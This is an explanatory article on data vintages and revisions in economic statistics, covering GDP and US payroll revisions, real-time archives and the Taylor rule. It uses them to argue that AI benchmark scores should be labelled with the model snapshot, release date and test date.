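# Data Vintages in Economic Statistics and the Dating of AI Benchmark Results

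## What is a data vintage, and what dates lie behind an AI benchmark score?

In economic statistics, a vintage is the version of a figure that was available on a given date. Statistical offices publish a first estimate of a quarter's economic growth within weeks and then revise it for years, so careful economists record which version they used. Researchers who test artificial intelligence (AI) systems also publish figures, often the percentage of questions that a system got right. Many of them don't report when they ran the test, even though companies replace these systems every few months.

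A newspaper reader might meet both of these sentences on the same day:

> US GDP grew 5.2% in the first quarter of 1977.
>
> AI scores 68% on a medical exam.

GDP, or gross domestic product, is the total value of what an economy produces, and its growth rate normally leaves out the effect of rising prices. The statement that GDP grew 5.2% in the first quarter of 1977 gives the quarter but not the edition of the national accounts the number came from. The figure was 5.2% as of May 1977. Croushore and Stark (2000), in *A Funny Thing Happened on the Way to the Data Bank*, followed the same quarter through later editions and found 9.6% after an overhaul in late 1980 and 5.0% in May 2000. Each of these was the official growth rate for a while. (Strictly, the headline measure in 1977 was gross national product, a close relative of GDP.)

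The exam sentence has no date. "AI" could be any of many systems, the test could have taken place last week or three years ago, and the exam itself may have changed since. Iacono (2026), in *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, compares two ways of reporting such a score. The first, "GPT-4o, queried in September 2024, achieved 68%", is an observation with a date. (GPT-4o, made by the company OpenAI, is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce text of its own.) The second, "Large language models achieve 68%", omits the date and seems to describe whatever models exist when someone reads it, so it goes out of date even though the experiment is as sound as it was.

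### Reference period, vintage and revision

The reference period is the stretch of time that a statistic describes, here the first quarter of 1977. Users need to know it as well as the vintage, because one reference period can have several vintages. *A Taxonomy for Communicating Economic Statistics Releases, Products and Product Updates* (Evans, 2021), a paper for an international expert group on national accounts, gives an example in which a single quarter could have six. A country first publishes its GDP for the first quarter of 2021 on 30 May 2021. It may revise the figure a month later, in March 2022 when it updates its seasonal adjustment, in 2023 and 2024 as fuller sources come in, and in September 2028 to apply a new accounting standard.

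A revision is the difference between two vintages' figures for the same reference period. If the first vintage puts a year's growth at 0.5% and the second puts it at 0.4%, the revision is 0.1 percentage points downward. Revisions are routine and don't imply that anyone made a mistake. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026), a comparison of forecasting methods, counted about ten revisions to the average US GDP observation.

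Economists also use "vintage" slightly more broadly, to mean all the information available at a particular date. Croushore and Stark (2001) use it this way in *A real-time data set for macroeconomists*. Their August 1968 vintage contains each series from 1947 to the second quarter of 1968, as available on 15 August 1968. Both the narrow and the broad use fit a table with one axis for the period and one for the vintage.

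Croushore and Stark write X(t, s) for the level of a variable at time t in vintage s. Here, x(t, v) is the value for period t as published in vintage v. The growth rates below are invented.

| Quarter (t) | v = May 2024 | v = Aug 2024 | v = Nov 2024 | v = Feb 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 Q4 | 2.1 | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| 2024 Q1 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| 2024 Q2 | – | 3.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| 2024 Q3 | – | – | 0.8 | 1.5 |
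| 2024 Q4 | – | – | – | 1.7 |

Reading across a row, one follows a single quarter through its revisions. For the first quarter of 2024, x(2024 Q1, May 2024) is 1.4 and x(2024 Q1, Feb 2025) is 2.3. In general the revision between an earlier vintage v₁ and a later one v₂ is

x(t, v₂) − x(t, v₁),

which here comes to 0.9 percentage points. Reading down a column, one sees recent history as it looked on one date. The lowest number in each column is a first estimate, and the blanks are there because nobody can publish growth for a quarter that has not yet happened. Forecasters sometimes put the vintage in a superscript instead. In *Forecasting* (2020), a long review of the field, vintage t holds data only up to period t − 1, so its newest entry is y with subscript t − 1 and superscript t. The information is the same as in x(t, v), with the two dates in different places.

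Both dates matter even for a simple question, such as whether growth picked up between the first and second quarters of 2024. Growth rose from 1.9 to 3.0 in the August column but fell from 2.3 to 2.2 in the February column.

Real-time data are the figures people had at a past date. For someone making a decision in August 2024, they are the figures in the August column and nothing to the right of it. Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, says it publishes vintages partly so that users can see the data policymakers had when they made their decisions. Which figure is right depends on its purpose. The FRED Blog's *What can ALFRED do for you?* reports that the first release for September 2017 showed US employment falling by 33,000, while the next two releases showed it rising, by as many as 38,000. A historian needs the negative figure to explain what a central banker believed that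 October, but a later one to explain what happened to employment.

Economists have not settled on one way of labelling vintages. Evans notes that countries call theirs "provisional", "first", "preliminary", "second" or "final", and recommends a common format. A label in that format gives the kind of update, the number of days since the quarter ended, the frequency, the reference period and any earlier periods that the release revises.

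### Models, snapshots, aliases and configurations

The vocabulary for AI systems is newer and less precise. A model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called weights, which the developer sets by training the program on text and other data. After training, the weights stay fixed until the developer changes them. Researchers mostly use the strongest models over the internet, through the company that made them. They cannot inspect the weights, so they rely on the name the company provides to identify the model they are using.

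Some model names refer to a snapshot, a fixed build that the provider promises not to change. OpenAI's model documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* describes snapshots as a way to "lock in a specific version of the model". Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* similarly states that the weights behind a Claude model's identifier stay fixed and that an updated version gets a new identifier. It adds that the software around the weights, such as the safety filters and the system that routes requests, can change, which occasionally causes small differences in behaviour.

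An alias is a name that can point to different builds over time. "ChatGPT" is a familiar example, because OpenAI has replaced the model in that product many times. Programmers can also use the alias `chat-latest`. According to OpenAI's *Chat Latest*, it points to a model currently in use in ChatGPT and will be "regularly updated". OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) records updates to it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November. If one researcher gave `chat-latest` an exam in July and another gave it the same exam in September, both could truthfully write "we tested chat-latest", but they would have tested different builds.

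A model's name does not always show whether it is an alias or a snapshot. In Anthropic's scheme, `claude-sonnet-4-5` is an alias that points to the most recent dated snapshot, such as `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929`. The next name in the series, `claude-sonnet-4-6`, has the same format as the alias but is itself a snapshot, because Anthropic stopped putting dates in its identifiers with that generation. Anthropic describes this confusion as common.

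A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A medical exam benchmark, for example, could consist of several hundred multiple-choice questions, an answer key, and a rule that the score is the share of answers that match the key. The testers separately choose the configuration, which includes the wording of the prompt, how much reasoning the model may do before it answers, whether it can search the web or run code, what other software surrounds it, and how many attempts it gets.

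GPT-6 Astra has five levels of reasoning effort and supports ten tools, including web search. Varying only the effort level and whether web search is on gives ten ways to run the same benchmark with the same prompt. A score of 68% comes from one of these combinations, and the other nine may well produce different scores. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026), an audit of more than 18,000 studies that tested language models, looked for eight such settings, from the prompting strategy to the use of several models working together.

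### The dates behind a score

A GDP figure has two dates that matter, the period it covers and its vintage, while a benchmark score has at least five. The table uses an imaginary study that gives GPT-6 Astra a medical exam. The model's cutoff and release dates are real, and the other dates are made up.

| Date | What it refers to | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Training cutoff | The end of the period that the model's training data cover | 30 April 2026 |
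| Release date | The day the model became publicly available | 3 September 2026 |
| Test date | The day or period in which the researchers ran the evaluation | 12–16 October 2026 |
| Scoring version | The edition of the tasks, answer key and scoring rule behind the score | Answer key of 1 June 2026 |
| Publication date | The day the study appeared | 1 March 2027 |

The training cutoff limits what the model can have learned from its training data. This model's answers could not reflect a guideline that doctors adopted in July 2026 unless the testers let it search the web. The cutoff can also be ambiguous. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The training data run through July 2025, but the model's knowledge is most extensive and reliable only through January 2025. The snapshot's identifier carries a third date, in late September 2025, so dating the model by its cutoff instead of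 its name could shift the date by eight months.

A model's release date shows when it came out relative to its rivals and successors. A successor is a later model from the same provider and line. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November 2026, 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. The researchers in the example tested the newest model in its line. Although nothing went wrong in the research, the model had had a successor for more than three months by the time the study appeared. Model age, a measure that Iacono uses, is the time from a model's release to the publication of a study that tested it. Here it is 179 days.

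When a model is identified only by an alias, the test date is the only way to work out which build answered the questions. The date may seem unimportant for a snapshot, since the build should be the same in October as in December. The test date is also the date readers are least likely to be given. Gringras and Salahshoor found it stated in 18.4% of the studies whose full text they could check.

If a benchmark's maintainers correct a wrong answer in the key, the same responses from the same model can earn a different score under the new scoring version. The scoring version is easy to forget because people think of an exam as fixed.

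Nearly every reader sees the publication date, but it is the least informative date about the system. A reader who sees "March 2027" at the top of the imaginary study and "AI" in its title will naturally assume it describes AI in March 2027.

### The proposal

Under the proposal, a published benchmark result would carry a short vintage label stating which system the researchers tested, when it was released and when they tested it. For the imaginary study, with an invented score, the label could read: "GPT-6 Astra, released 3 September 2026, tested 12–16 October 2026: 68%." From that a reader can work out when the system was current, in this case from 3 September until its successor arrived on 17 November.

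Similar proposals already exist, and most are longer. Iacono recommends the form "snapshot X, run on date Y, achieved Z under configuration C", plus a note, added when a journal accepts the paper, on any important models released since the test. Gringras and Salahshoor offer a 13-item checklist called VERSIO-AI. They want journal editors and peer reviewers to enforce it and funders to make it a condition of grants.

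A label helps readers who did not see how a result was produced. Gringras and Salahshoor imagine a clinical study of GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap model, with its questions put plainly and with no reasoning mode, tools or web search. The abstract states that language models fail at clinical diagnosis, a newspaper reports that AI fails at diagnosis, and a doctor who reads both comes to believe it. Nobody in this chain was careless by ordinary standards, but the doctor never saw the few words that would have tied the finding to one model in one setting.

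People who work with many studies have a more practical interest. Someone comparing twenty exam scores from different years needs to know which differences could come from changes in the models, and publication dates are a poor guide to that. Other researchers want to repeat a test. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, a user asks the company for "a dated snapshot whose behavior won't change out from under published results". A label cannot keep an old build available, but it records which build a researcher would need to ask for.

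Iacono stresses, however, that age does not measure quality, and that an old result can remain the best evidence about the system the researchers tested. A newer model might score about the same on the exam. Gringras and Salahshoor similarly caution that a study can be right even if it is far behind the frontier, meaning the most capable model publicly available at a given date. Some findings also don't depend on the model being new. Research on whether patients trust a chatbot's advice may hold for years, while the claim that "AI cannot pass this exam" can become false with the next release.

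## Why are economic figures revised, by how much, and how are old versions kept?

Statistical offices revise their figures because they publish them before all the evidence has arrived. The US Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles the country's GDP, publishes its first figure for a quarter about 30 days after the quarter ends. Tax records and other thorough sources take months or years to become available. If BEA waited for them, it might publish GDP only every five years, when the results of a nationwide economic census come out (BEA, 2026).

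### One quarter's figure over 23 years

BEA's first figure, the advance estimate, is based on partial data, with the gaps filled by projecting recent trends. A second estimate follows about 60 days after the end of the quarter and a third after about 90. According to *Reliability of GDP and Related NIPA Estimates* (2002), for example, BEA has to extrapolate foreign trade and business inventories for the last month of the quarter in the advance estimate, but has survey and customs data for that month by the second. Both components are volatile, so a wrong guess about one month can noticeably shift the total.

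After the third estimate, the figure usually does not change until the next annual update, which BEA now publishes each September using fuller sources such as tax records. About every five years, BEA also publishes a comprehensive revision, in which it can change definitions and methods and recalculate figures going back decades.

The growth rate for the first quarter of 1977, which Croushore and Stark tracked until 2000, was revised in all of these ways. US growth rates are annualized, meaning each is how much the economy would grow in a year if it kept up that quarter's pace.

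| Vintage | Growth in 1977 Q1 (%) | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| May 1977 | 5.2 | First estimate in the data set |
| August 1977 | 7.5 | Annual revision with new source data |
| August 1978 | 7.3 | More source data, including tax returns |
| August 1979 | 8.9 | Still more source data |
| Late 1980 | 9.6 | Comprehensive revision |
| August 1982 | 8.9 | Minor change |
| February 1986 | 5.6 | Comprehensive revision of late 1985 |
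| Late 1991 | 6.0 | Comprehensive revision |
| February 1996 | 5.3 | Comprehensive revision of January 1996 |
| May 1997 | 4.9 | Output data made consistent with new data on wealth |
| Early 2000 | 5.0 | Slight upward revision |

The 1977 estimate in the first row is almost the same as the figure in the last row, but in between the figure nearly doubled and then fell back. New records explain the changes in the first two and a half years. The biggest change, from 8.9% to 5.6%, came almost nine years after the quarter, in an overhaul of the whole series.

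### Late data, seasonal factors and new definitions

The monthly US jobs figures show most clearly how late data lead to revisions. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) estimates them from a survey of about 119,000 businesses and government agencies. BLS staff usually have 9 to 16 days to collect answers for the first estimate, according to Manning and Mance's *Recent Developments in Current Employment Statistics*. Some employers miss the deadline because their pay period hasn't ended yet, so BLS keeps collecting answers for another six weeks and publishes two further estimates. New firms take longer to include. They don't appear in the tax records from which BLS draws its sample until seven to nine months after they open, and in practice BLS has no data from them for at least a year. Until then, it uses a statistical model to estimate how many jobs they have created.

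Seasonal adjustment can change a jobs figure even if no employer changes an answer. In July 2025 the raw number of US jobs fell by over a million, while the seasonally adjusted number rose by 73,000. The adjustment removes the change that is normal for the time of year, which statisticians estimate from past years. Each new month of data alters that estimate a little, and even a small change can move the headline figure by tens of thousands of jobs. For some series this is nearly the only source of revisions. Croushore and Stark note that the US consumer price index is revised only when its seasonal factors or its base year change.

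The FRED Blog's *Revisions to BLS employment data* (2025) shows how to separate the two causes. On 1 August 2025, BLS lowered its seasonally adjusted job growth for May and June by a combined 258,000. It lowered the unadjusted figures, which seasonal factors cannot affect, by 182,000, so that part came from late survey answers. The remaining 76,000 came from recalculated seasonal factors.

Some revisions change a definition, so the new figure measures something slightly different from the old one. Around the end of 1991, the headline measure of US output switched from gross national product, which counts what a country's residents produce anywhere in the world, to GDP, which counts what anyone produces inside its borders. In October 1999, BEA began to count software bought by businesses and government as an investment instead of an office expense. That overhaul raised the average growth reported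 for the previous two decades.

Until 1996, BEA removed inflation by valuing every year's output at the prices of one base year, so changing the base year revised past growth rates. Suppose an economy makes 10 computers and 100 loaves of bread in one year, and 20 computers and 100 loaves in the next, while the price of a computer falls from $10 to $2 and a loaf stays at $1. Output rises 50% at the first year's prices (from $200 to $300), but only 17% at the second year's prices (from $120 to $140).

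In January 1996, BEA moved to chain weighting. This method compares each period with the one before it, using the prices of both, and links the results. In the example, it gives the geometric mean of the two answers, about 32%. Changing the base year no longer affects growth rates.

Updating definitions can change figures far more when an office has not revised them for a long time. In November 2010, Ghana's statistical service raised its estimate of the country's 2006 GDP by about 60%. It had moved the base year from 1993 to 2006, replaced accounting rules from 1968 with those of 1993, and found better sources. Services' share of the economy was about 16 percentage points higher than in the old series. Because the service made all these changes at once, the 60% reflects both new definitions and better data.

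One might hope that revisions matter only for single quarters and average out over longer periods. They do shrink, but they don't disappear. Croushore and Stark calculated average annual growth of US real output over five-year periods, using the last vintage before each of six comprehensive revisions:

| Period | Nov 1975 | Nov 1980 | Nov 1985 | Nov 1991 | Nov 1995 | Aug 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
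| 1949 Q4 – 1954 Q4 | 5.2 | 5.1 | 5.1 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 5.3 |
| 1954 Q4 – 1959 Q4 | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.7 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 1959 Q4 – 1964 Q4 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 1964 Q4 – 1969 Q4 | 4.3 | 4.0 | 4.1 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 1969 Q4 – 1974 Q4 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| 1974 Q4 – 1979 Q4 | – | 3.7 | 3.9 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 3.9 |
| 1979 Q4 – 1984 Q4 | – | – | 2.2 | 2.0 | 1.9 | 2.2 |
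| 1984 Q4 – 1989 Q4 | – | – | – | 3.2 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 1989 Q4 – 1994 Q4 | – | – | – | – | 2.3 | 1.9 |

The figures change most between the 1985 and 1991 vintages, when the base year moved from 1972 to 1982, and between the 1995 and 1999 vintages, when chain weighting was introduced. The switch from gross national product to GDP came between the 1991 and 1995 vintages, and no figure changes by more than 0.2 points between those two.

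A revision of half a percentage point to annual growth adds up to about 2.5% of output over five years. It can also reverse a comparison between periods. In the 1995 vintage, the economy grew faster in the early 1990s than in the early 1980s (2.3% against 1.9%), but in the 1999 vintage it grew more slowly (1.9% against 2.2%). Components of output are revised much more than the total. Growth in business investment in the early 1990s was revised down from 5.7% a year in the 1995 vintage to 2.7% in the 1999 vintage.

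### How large are GDP revisions?

BEA's most recent full study of its revisions covers 1999 to 2022. Fixler, de Francisco and Schaaf (2024), in *Revisions to Gross Domestic Product, Gross Domestic Income, and Their Major Components*, use two averages. If E is the growth rate in an early vintage, L the rate in a later one, and n the number of quarters, then

mean revision = (1/n) Σ (L − E)

mean absolute revision = (1/n) Σ |L − E|.

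The mean revision shows whether early estimates tend to be too high or too low, and the mean absolute revision shows how far off they are in either direction. For real GDP, from the advance estimate to the latest figure, the mean revision was 0.00 percentage points and the mean absolute revision was 1.21. The advance estimates were therefore not biased on average, but a typical one later moved by more than a point. (Because the rates are annualized, 1.21 points corresponds to about 0.3% of a quarter's output.)

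The parts of GDP are revised more than the whole. The mean absolute revision was 1.08 points for consumer spending, 4.08 for spending on durable goods such as cars, and 8.31 for business investment in structures.

The third estimate draws on two more months of data than the advance estimate but is hardly any closer to the latest figure. The mean absolute revision from the third estimate to the latest was 1.19 points, almost the same as from the advance estimate. Revisions within the first 90 days are smaller, and BEA puts their average at 0.52 points for 2000–2024. BEA (2023) says revisions measured against the latest figures are larger because they include comprehensive revisions, which bring major improvements to the accounts.

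BEA also reports that the early revisions have shrunk by more than half since 2010–2014. It has received some Census Bureau data earlier since 2015, which may be part of the reason. It is impossible to know yet whether the estimates for recent quarters will also be revised less in the long run, because many of those quarters have not been through a comprehensive revision.

Fixler and colleagues conclude that the early estimates are reliable, meaning that they give much the same picture as later estimates of the same quarter. They distinguish this from accuracy, which is closeness to the true GDP that nobody can observe. On one of their measures, the advance estimate and the latest figure agreed 97% of the time on whether GDP, before adjustment for inflation, had grown or shrunk. But GDP measured this way grows in nearly every quarter, so someone who always guessed "up" would also do very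 well.

### The payroll revisions of 2025 and 2026

On 1 August 2025, in *The Employment Situation* (2025), BLS cut its estimates of job growth from 144,000 to 19,000 for May and from 147,000 to 14,000 for June. BLS called these revisions "larger than normal". The table gives the estimates of monthly job growth as they stood on five dates, in thousands and seasonally adjusted. The first figure for May, 139,000, comes from The Journalist's Resource, a site that explains research to reporters.

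| Month | 6 June 2025 | 3 July 2025 | 1 August 2025 | 10 February 2026 | 11 February 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | 139 | 144 | 19 | 19 | 13 |
| June 2025 | – | 147 | 14 | −13 | −20 |
| July 2025 | – | – | 73 | 72 | 64 |

The early figures were not very precise, although they had looked healthy. BLS considered a monthly change statistically significant only if it was larger than about 136,000, and the first estimates for May and June were just above that.

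The last column includes a different kind of revision. Once a year BLS replaces its survey-based estimate for March with a nearly complete count from unemployment insurance tax records, and adjusts other months to fit. BLS calls this "benchmarking", a term unrelated to AI benchmarks. In September 2025, *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2025) estimated that the survey had overstated March 2025 employment by 911,000. The final figure, published in February 2026, was 862,000, or 898,000 after seasonal adjustment.

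The final revision was 0.5% of all jobs, which was unusually large. BLS's *CES Benchmark Announcement* (2026) shows that these revisions had averaged 0.2% over the previous ten years and never exceeded 0.3%. Annual job growth is a small difference between two very large numbers, so an error of this size has a big effect on it. BLS's *The Employment Situation* (2026) lowered job growth for 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000.

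BLS's preliminary research pointed to two main causes. Some businesses had reported more employees to the survey than to the tax system, and businesses that never answered the survey had fewer employees in the tax records than those that did. The next revision, also downward, looks much smaller. In August 2026, BLS's *Current Employment Statistics Preliminary Benchmark (National)* (2026) estimated it at 79,000 jobs, or 0.1%. BLS will publish the final figure in February 2027.

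Hours after the jobs report of 1 August 2025, President Donald Trump fired BLS commissioner Erika McEntarfer. He wrote that the numbers were "RIGGED in order to make the Republicans, and ME, look bad", but gave no evidence, according to *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report* (Camino Gonzalez, 2025). The same day, the White House published *BLS Has Lengthy History of Inaccuracies, Incompetence* (2025), which listed earlier downward revisions and accused the agency of consistently publishing overly optimistic figures.

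These two complaints are hard to reconcile, because if the original figures for May and June were too optimistic, the lower ones that angered the president were closer to the truth. The president also said that BLS had waited until just after the 2024 election to remove 818,000 jobs from its count, but The Dispatch, a news site, pointed out that the agency had published that revision in August 2024, before the vote.

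The evidence against manipulation is strong. The American Statistical Association's *Statements Supporting Objective Official Statistics* (2025) notes that the commissioner has no role in producing the estimates and sees them only shortly before their release. In one of the statements, Michael Strain of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, found that 10 revisions of more than 100,000 jobs over three decades were downward and 26 were upward. After McEntarfer left, BLS lowered its June figure twice more.

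A fairer question is whether the survey had become less dependable. Manning and Mance, who work at BLS, acknowledge that response rates have fallen in the 2020s. The American Association for Public Opinion Research, a professional body for survey researchers, defended the commissioner but thought it appropriate to ask whether the methods were still robust. BLS has since changed its model for estimating jobs at new and closing firms, which now uses current survey answers every month.

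The White House was also right that early figures have consequences. It quoted newspaper reports from June and July 2025 that the strong jobs numbers had given the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, more reason to wait before cutting interest rates.

The IMF, which publishes manuals for statisticians, recommends that statistical offices announce revisions in advance and explain them, partly to avoid unnecessary criticism. The BLS did much of this, but it did little to prevent criticism. Its release of 1 August explained the monthly revisions and gave the date and time of the next announcement about the annual revision.

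### News and noise

A large revision can occur even when the statistical office made the best possible use of what it knew, or it can result from avoidable errors in the first estimate. In 1986 the economists Gregory Mankiw and Matthew Shapiro applied a method for distinguishing these cases to US output. Here p is the first estimate for a quarter, f is the final value, and r = f − p is the revision.

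In the news model, the first estimate is an efficient forecast of the final value:

f = p + n, where n is uncorrelated with p.

The revision, n, consists entirely of information that arrived after the first estimate, so nobody could have predicted it from that estimate or from anything else the office knew at the time.

In the noise model, the first estimate is the final value plus a measurement error:

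p = f + e, where e is uncorrelated with f.

The revision is now −e, which removes the error. A survey that happened to reach too many growing firms would produce this kind of error.

The news and noise models differ on whether first estimates or final values vary more from quarter to quarter. Under news, var(f) = var(p) + var(n), so final values vary more. First estimates vary less because a careful forecaster with little information stays near the average. Under noise, var(p) = var(f) + var(e), so first estimates vary more.

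Economists can test each model with a regression, which finds the straight line that best fits the data:

- To test for news, regress the final value on the first estimate, f = α + βp + u. The news model implies α = 0 and β = 1.
- To test for noise, swap them, p = α + βf + u. The noise model implies α = 0 and β = 1 in this regression.

(In both, u is whatever the line leaves unexplained.)

Noise makes revisions predictable. The covariance between the revision and the first estimate is cov(−e, f + e) = −var(e), so a regression of r on p has the slope

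−var(e) / [var(f) + var(e)],

which is negative. Suppose growth averages 3%, final values have a variance of 4, and the errors have a variance of 1. The slope is then −1/5. If the office announces growth of 8%, which is 5 points above average, one should expect it to revise the figure down by 1 point, to 7%. Under news the slope is zero, and 8% remains the best guess. A stricter test of the news model adds other facts that were available when the first estimate came out, such as share prices or earlier revisions. None of them should help to predict the revision either.

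Mankiw and Shapiro found that revisions to US output behaved mostly like news. In earlier work with David Runkle, they had found that revisions to the US money supply were closer to noise, so the type of revision can differ between series from the same country.

Later work has given less support to the pure news model. Croushore and Stark cite several studies from the 1990s which found that revisions are "somewhat forecastable". National income figures available when BEA publishes its third estimate of US GDP help predict how it will later revise that estimate. Revisions to gross domestic income, which measures the economy by adding up earnings instead of spending, show little sign of being predictable.

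Both models can also fail for the same series if its revisions contain some news and some noise. The tests require a final value, but any value may be revised again. For the first quarter of 1977, a researcher who picked the 1980 vintage as final would have recorded an upward revision of 4.4 points, and one who picked the 2000 vintage a downward revision of 0.2. Neither model is much help with a revision that comes from reclassifying software, because a statistical office can't reasonably be expected to forecast its own future definitions.

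### How economists keep old versions

All of this research requires old figures, which for a long time nobody had in usable form. A statistical office's current tables contain only the latest vintage, because each revision overwrites the previous figure.

Dean Croushore and Tom Stark, at the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, began collecting old vintages in 1991. Their data set has one vintage for the middle of each quarter, starting in November 1965, because that is when forecasters in a survey the bank uses make their predictions. By 2000 it covered 23 variables. Each vintage contains most of the series in full, so the data set shows the recent economic history that was available in each quarter.

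In ALFRED, the archive run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, each value has a start date and an end date, which mark the period when it was the current figure. Total US employment in June 2025, seasonally adjusted and in thousands, would look like this:

| Value | Start date | End date |
|---|---|---|
| 159,724 | 3 July 2025 | 31 July 2025 |
| 159,466 | 1 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 |
| 159,439 | 5 September 2025 | 10 February 2026 |
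| 158,478 | 11 February 2026 | still current |

To reconstruct what people knew on 20 August 2025, a user selects every value whose start date is on or before that day and whose end date is on or after it. This returns 159,466 for June. The format works for any day, not just the middle of a quarter, and does not store a value again when a new release leaves it unchanged.

Either archive can produce a table like the payroll one above, with a column for each vintage. Economists call it a revision triangle because the filled cells form a rough triangle. Subtracting one column from another gives the revisions for every period, which are the data used in the averages and regressions above.

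*Frontiers of Real-Time Data Analysis* (2008), a survey of the field, reports that researchers around the world have improved on the early real-time data sets.

Rebuilding vintages after the fact takes a lot of work. Croushore and Stark's team needed eight years to reach the version they described in 2001, although the job was in principle just typing old numbers into spreadsheets. Many undergraduate interns worked through printed issues of BEA's journal, the *Survey of Current Business*. The hardest part was often establishing when a revised figure had become available, because publications did not always include that date. The date mattered because a vintage of 15 February should not contain a figure from the third week of February. When the team was unsure of a figure's date, they left the figure out until they could establish it.

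They also had to catch their own typing errors, so they checked that components added up to totals and plotted the series to look for odd jumps. The first check doesn't work for vintages after January 1996, because chain-weighted components do not sum to the total.

Croushore and Stark remark that the data set would have been easy to make "if only someone had collected the data as time went on". The bank's research assistants now add a new vintage every three months. Some older figures for the money supply and bank reserves were still missing when the two economists described their work, and the project's web page had a note about them in case a reader knew where to find them.

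## What goes wrong when economists mix vintages?

Suppose an economist wants to know whether US business investment grew faster in the early 1990s than in the late 1980s. She has two data sets, one from 1991 and one from 1999. The 1991 data show growth of 2.7% a year from 1984 to 1989, and the 1999 data show the same rate from 1989 to 1994. She concludes that the pace did not change.

Both figures were official and she copied them correctly, but the conclusion is wrong. Here are the same growth rates by vintage, as Croushore and Stark list them:

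| Period | Nov 1991 | Nov 1995 | Aug 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 Q4 – 1989 Q4 | 2.7 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| 1989 Q4 – 1994 Q4 | – | 5.7 | 2.7 |
| Change | – | +4.7 | +1.6 |

Investment growth sped up in both of the vintages that cover the two periods. The economist missed this because she took one number from the first column and the other from the last. In the notation x(t, v), for period t as published in vintage v, her comparison has two parts:

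x(t₂, v₂) − x(t₁, v₁) = [x(t₂, v₂) − x(t₁, v₂)] + [x(t₁, v₂) − x(t₁, v₁)].

The first bracket is the change between the two periods within the later vintage, 2.7 − 1.1 = 1.6. The second is the revision to the earlier period, 1.1 − 2.7 = −1.6. Here they happen to cancel, but with other columns the revision can exaggerate a change. Growth from 1979 to 1984 was 4.6% in the 1985 vintage. Someone who compared that with the 1995 vintage's 1.0% for the late 1980s would find that growth slowed by 3.6 points, but within the 1995 vintage it slowed by 1.4 points. The same arithmetic applies to any two figures from different editions, including AI benchmark scores computed with different answer keys.

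Using a single vintage gives the right direction here, but the size depends on the vintage, with 4.7 points in one column and 1.6 in the other. Croushore and Stark attribute the drop from 5.7% to 2.7% largely to chain weighting, which changed the measured growth of spending on equipment, especially computers.

Mixing levels instead of growth rates can produce much bigger errors, but they are easier to notice. *Data Revisions and Real-Time Forecasting* (Clements and Galvão, 2019) reproduces part of the Philadelphia archive, in which US GDP for the first quarter of 2013 first appears as $13,750 billion and GDP for the second quarter, one vintage later, as $15,649 billion. Dividing the second figure by the first gives growth of 13.8% in three months. Growth within the later vintage was 0.4%. Between the two vintages, BEA had published a comprehensive revision that restated the whole series in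 the prices of a more recent year. Quarterly GDP growth of 13.8% is implausible, whereas the 2.7% for business investment looks normal.

### Two different errors

In both examples, someone combined figures that statisticians had revised to different degrees. Judging a past decision by data that nobody had at the time is a separate error.

Taking all the figures from one vintage normally prevents the first error, but it prevents the second only if that vintage was current on the day of the decision.

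### Interest rates and the figures of the time

Research on the Federal Reserve has produced the best-known examples of judging decisions by later data. In 1993 the economist John Taylor proposed a formula for the federal funds rate, the overnight interest rate between banks that the Federal Reserve steers:

R = 2 + π + ½(π − 2) + ½y = 1 + 1.5π + 0.5y.

R is the recommended rate, π is inflation over the past four quarters, and y is the output gap, the percentage by which output exceeds its potential (the level the economy can sustain). The 2s are Taylor's assumptions for the normal interest rate after inflation and for the inflation target. If inflation is 3% and output is 2% below potential, the rule recommends 1 + 4.5 − 1 = 4.5%.

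The rule became famous partly because it matched what the Federal Reserve had actually done since 1987. But Taylor's calculation relied on revised data, and no policymaker could have followed the rule with those numbers. Orphanides (1997), in *Monetary Policy Rules Based on Real-Time Data*, a working paper that came out as a journal article in 2001, recalculated the rule for each quarter from 1987 to 1992. For the real-time version he used estimates that the Federal Reserve's staff had prepared for its rate-setting committee in the middle of that quarter. The averages, in percent, were:

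| | Figures of the time | Figures of late 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Inflation | 3.5 | 3.8 |
| Output gap | −1.3 | −0.2 |
| Rate recommended by the rule | 5.6 | 6.5 |
| Actual federal funds rate | 6.8 | 6.8 |

The later figures raise the average recommendation by almost a full percentage point. The output gap and inflation each account for about half of that increase. In one quarter, the two recommendations differ by nearly 2 points.

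The rule also tracked the ups and downs of policy less well with the data available at the time. The difference between the actual rate and the recommended one had a standard deviation of 0.68 points with those data and 0.52 with the 1994 data. The quarterly change in the federal funds rate had a standard deviation of 0.54. An observer who always predicted no change would therefore have been more accurate than one who applied Taylor's rule to the staff's estimates from the time.

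The year 1992 shows how this can mislead historians. With revised data, the Federal Reserve seemed to have kept interest rates lower than the rule recommended, and some observers explained this as a response to "financial headwinds", unusual financial difficulties that were slowing the recovery. But the recovery looked much weaker in the figures available in 1992 than it did after several revisions. With those earlier figures, the rule recommended a rate below the actual one throughout the year, so there was no unusually low rate to explain.

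Orphanides (2002) makes a similar argument about the 1970s, whose high inflation many economists blame on bad monetary policy. He argues that the decisions of those years are consistent with a modern, systematic, forward-looking approach. If he is right, a better rule alone would not have prevented the mistakes.

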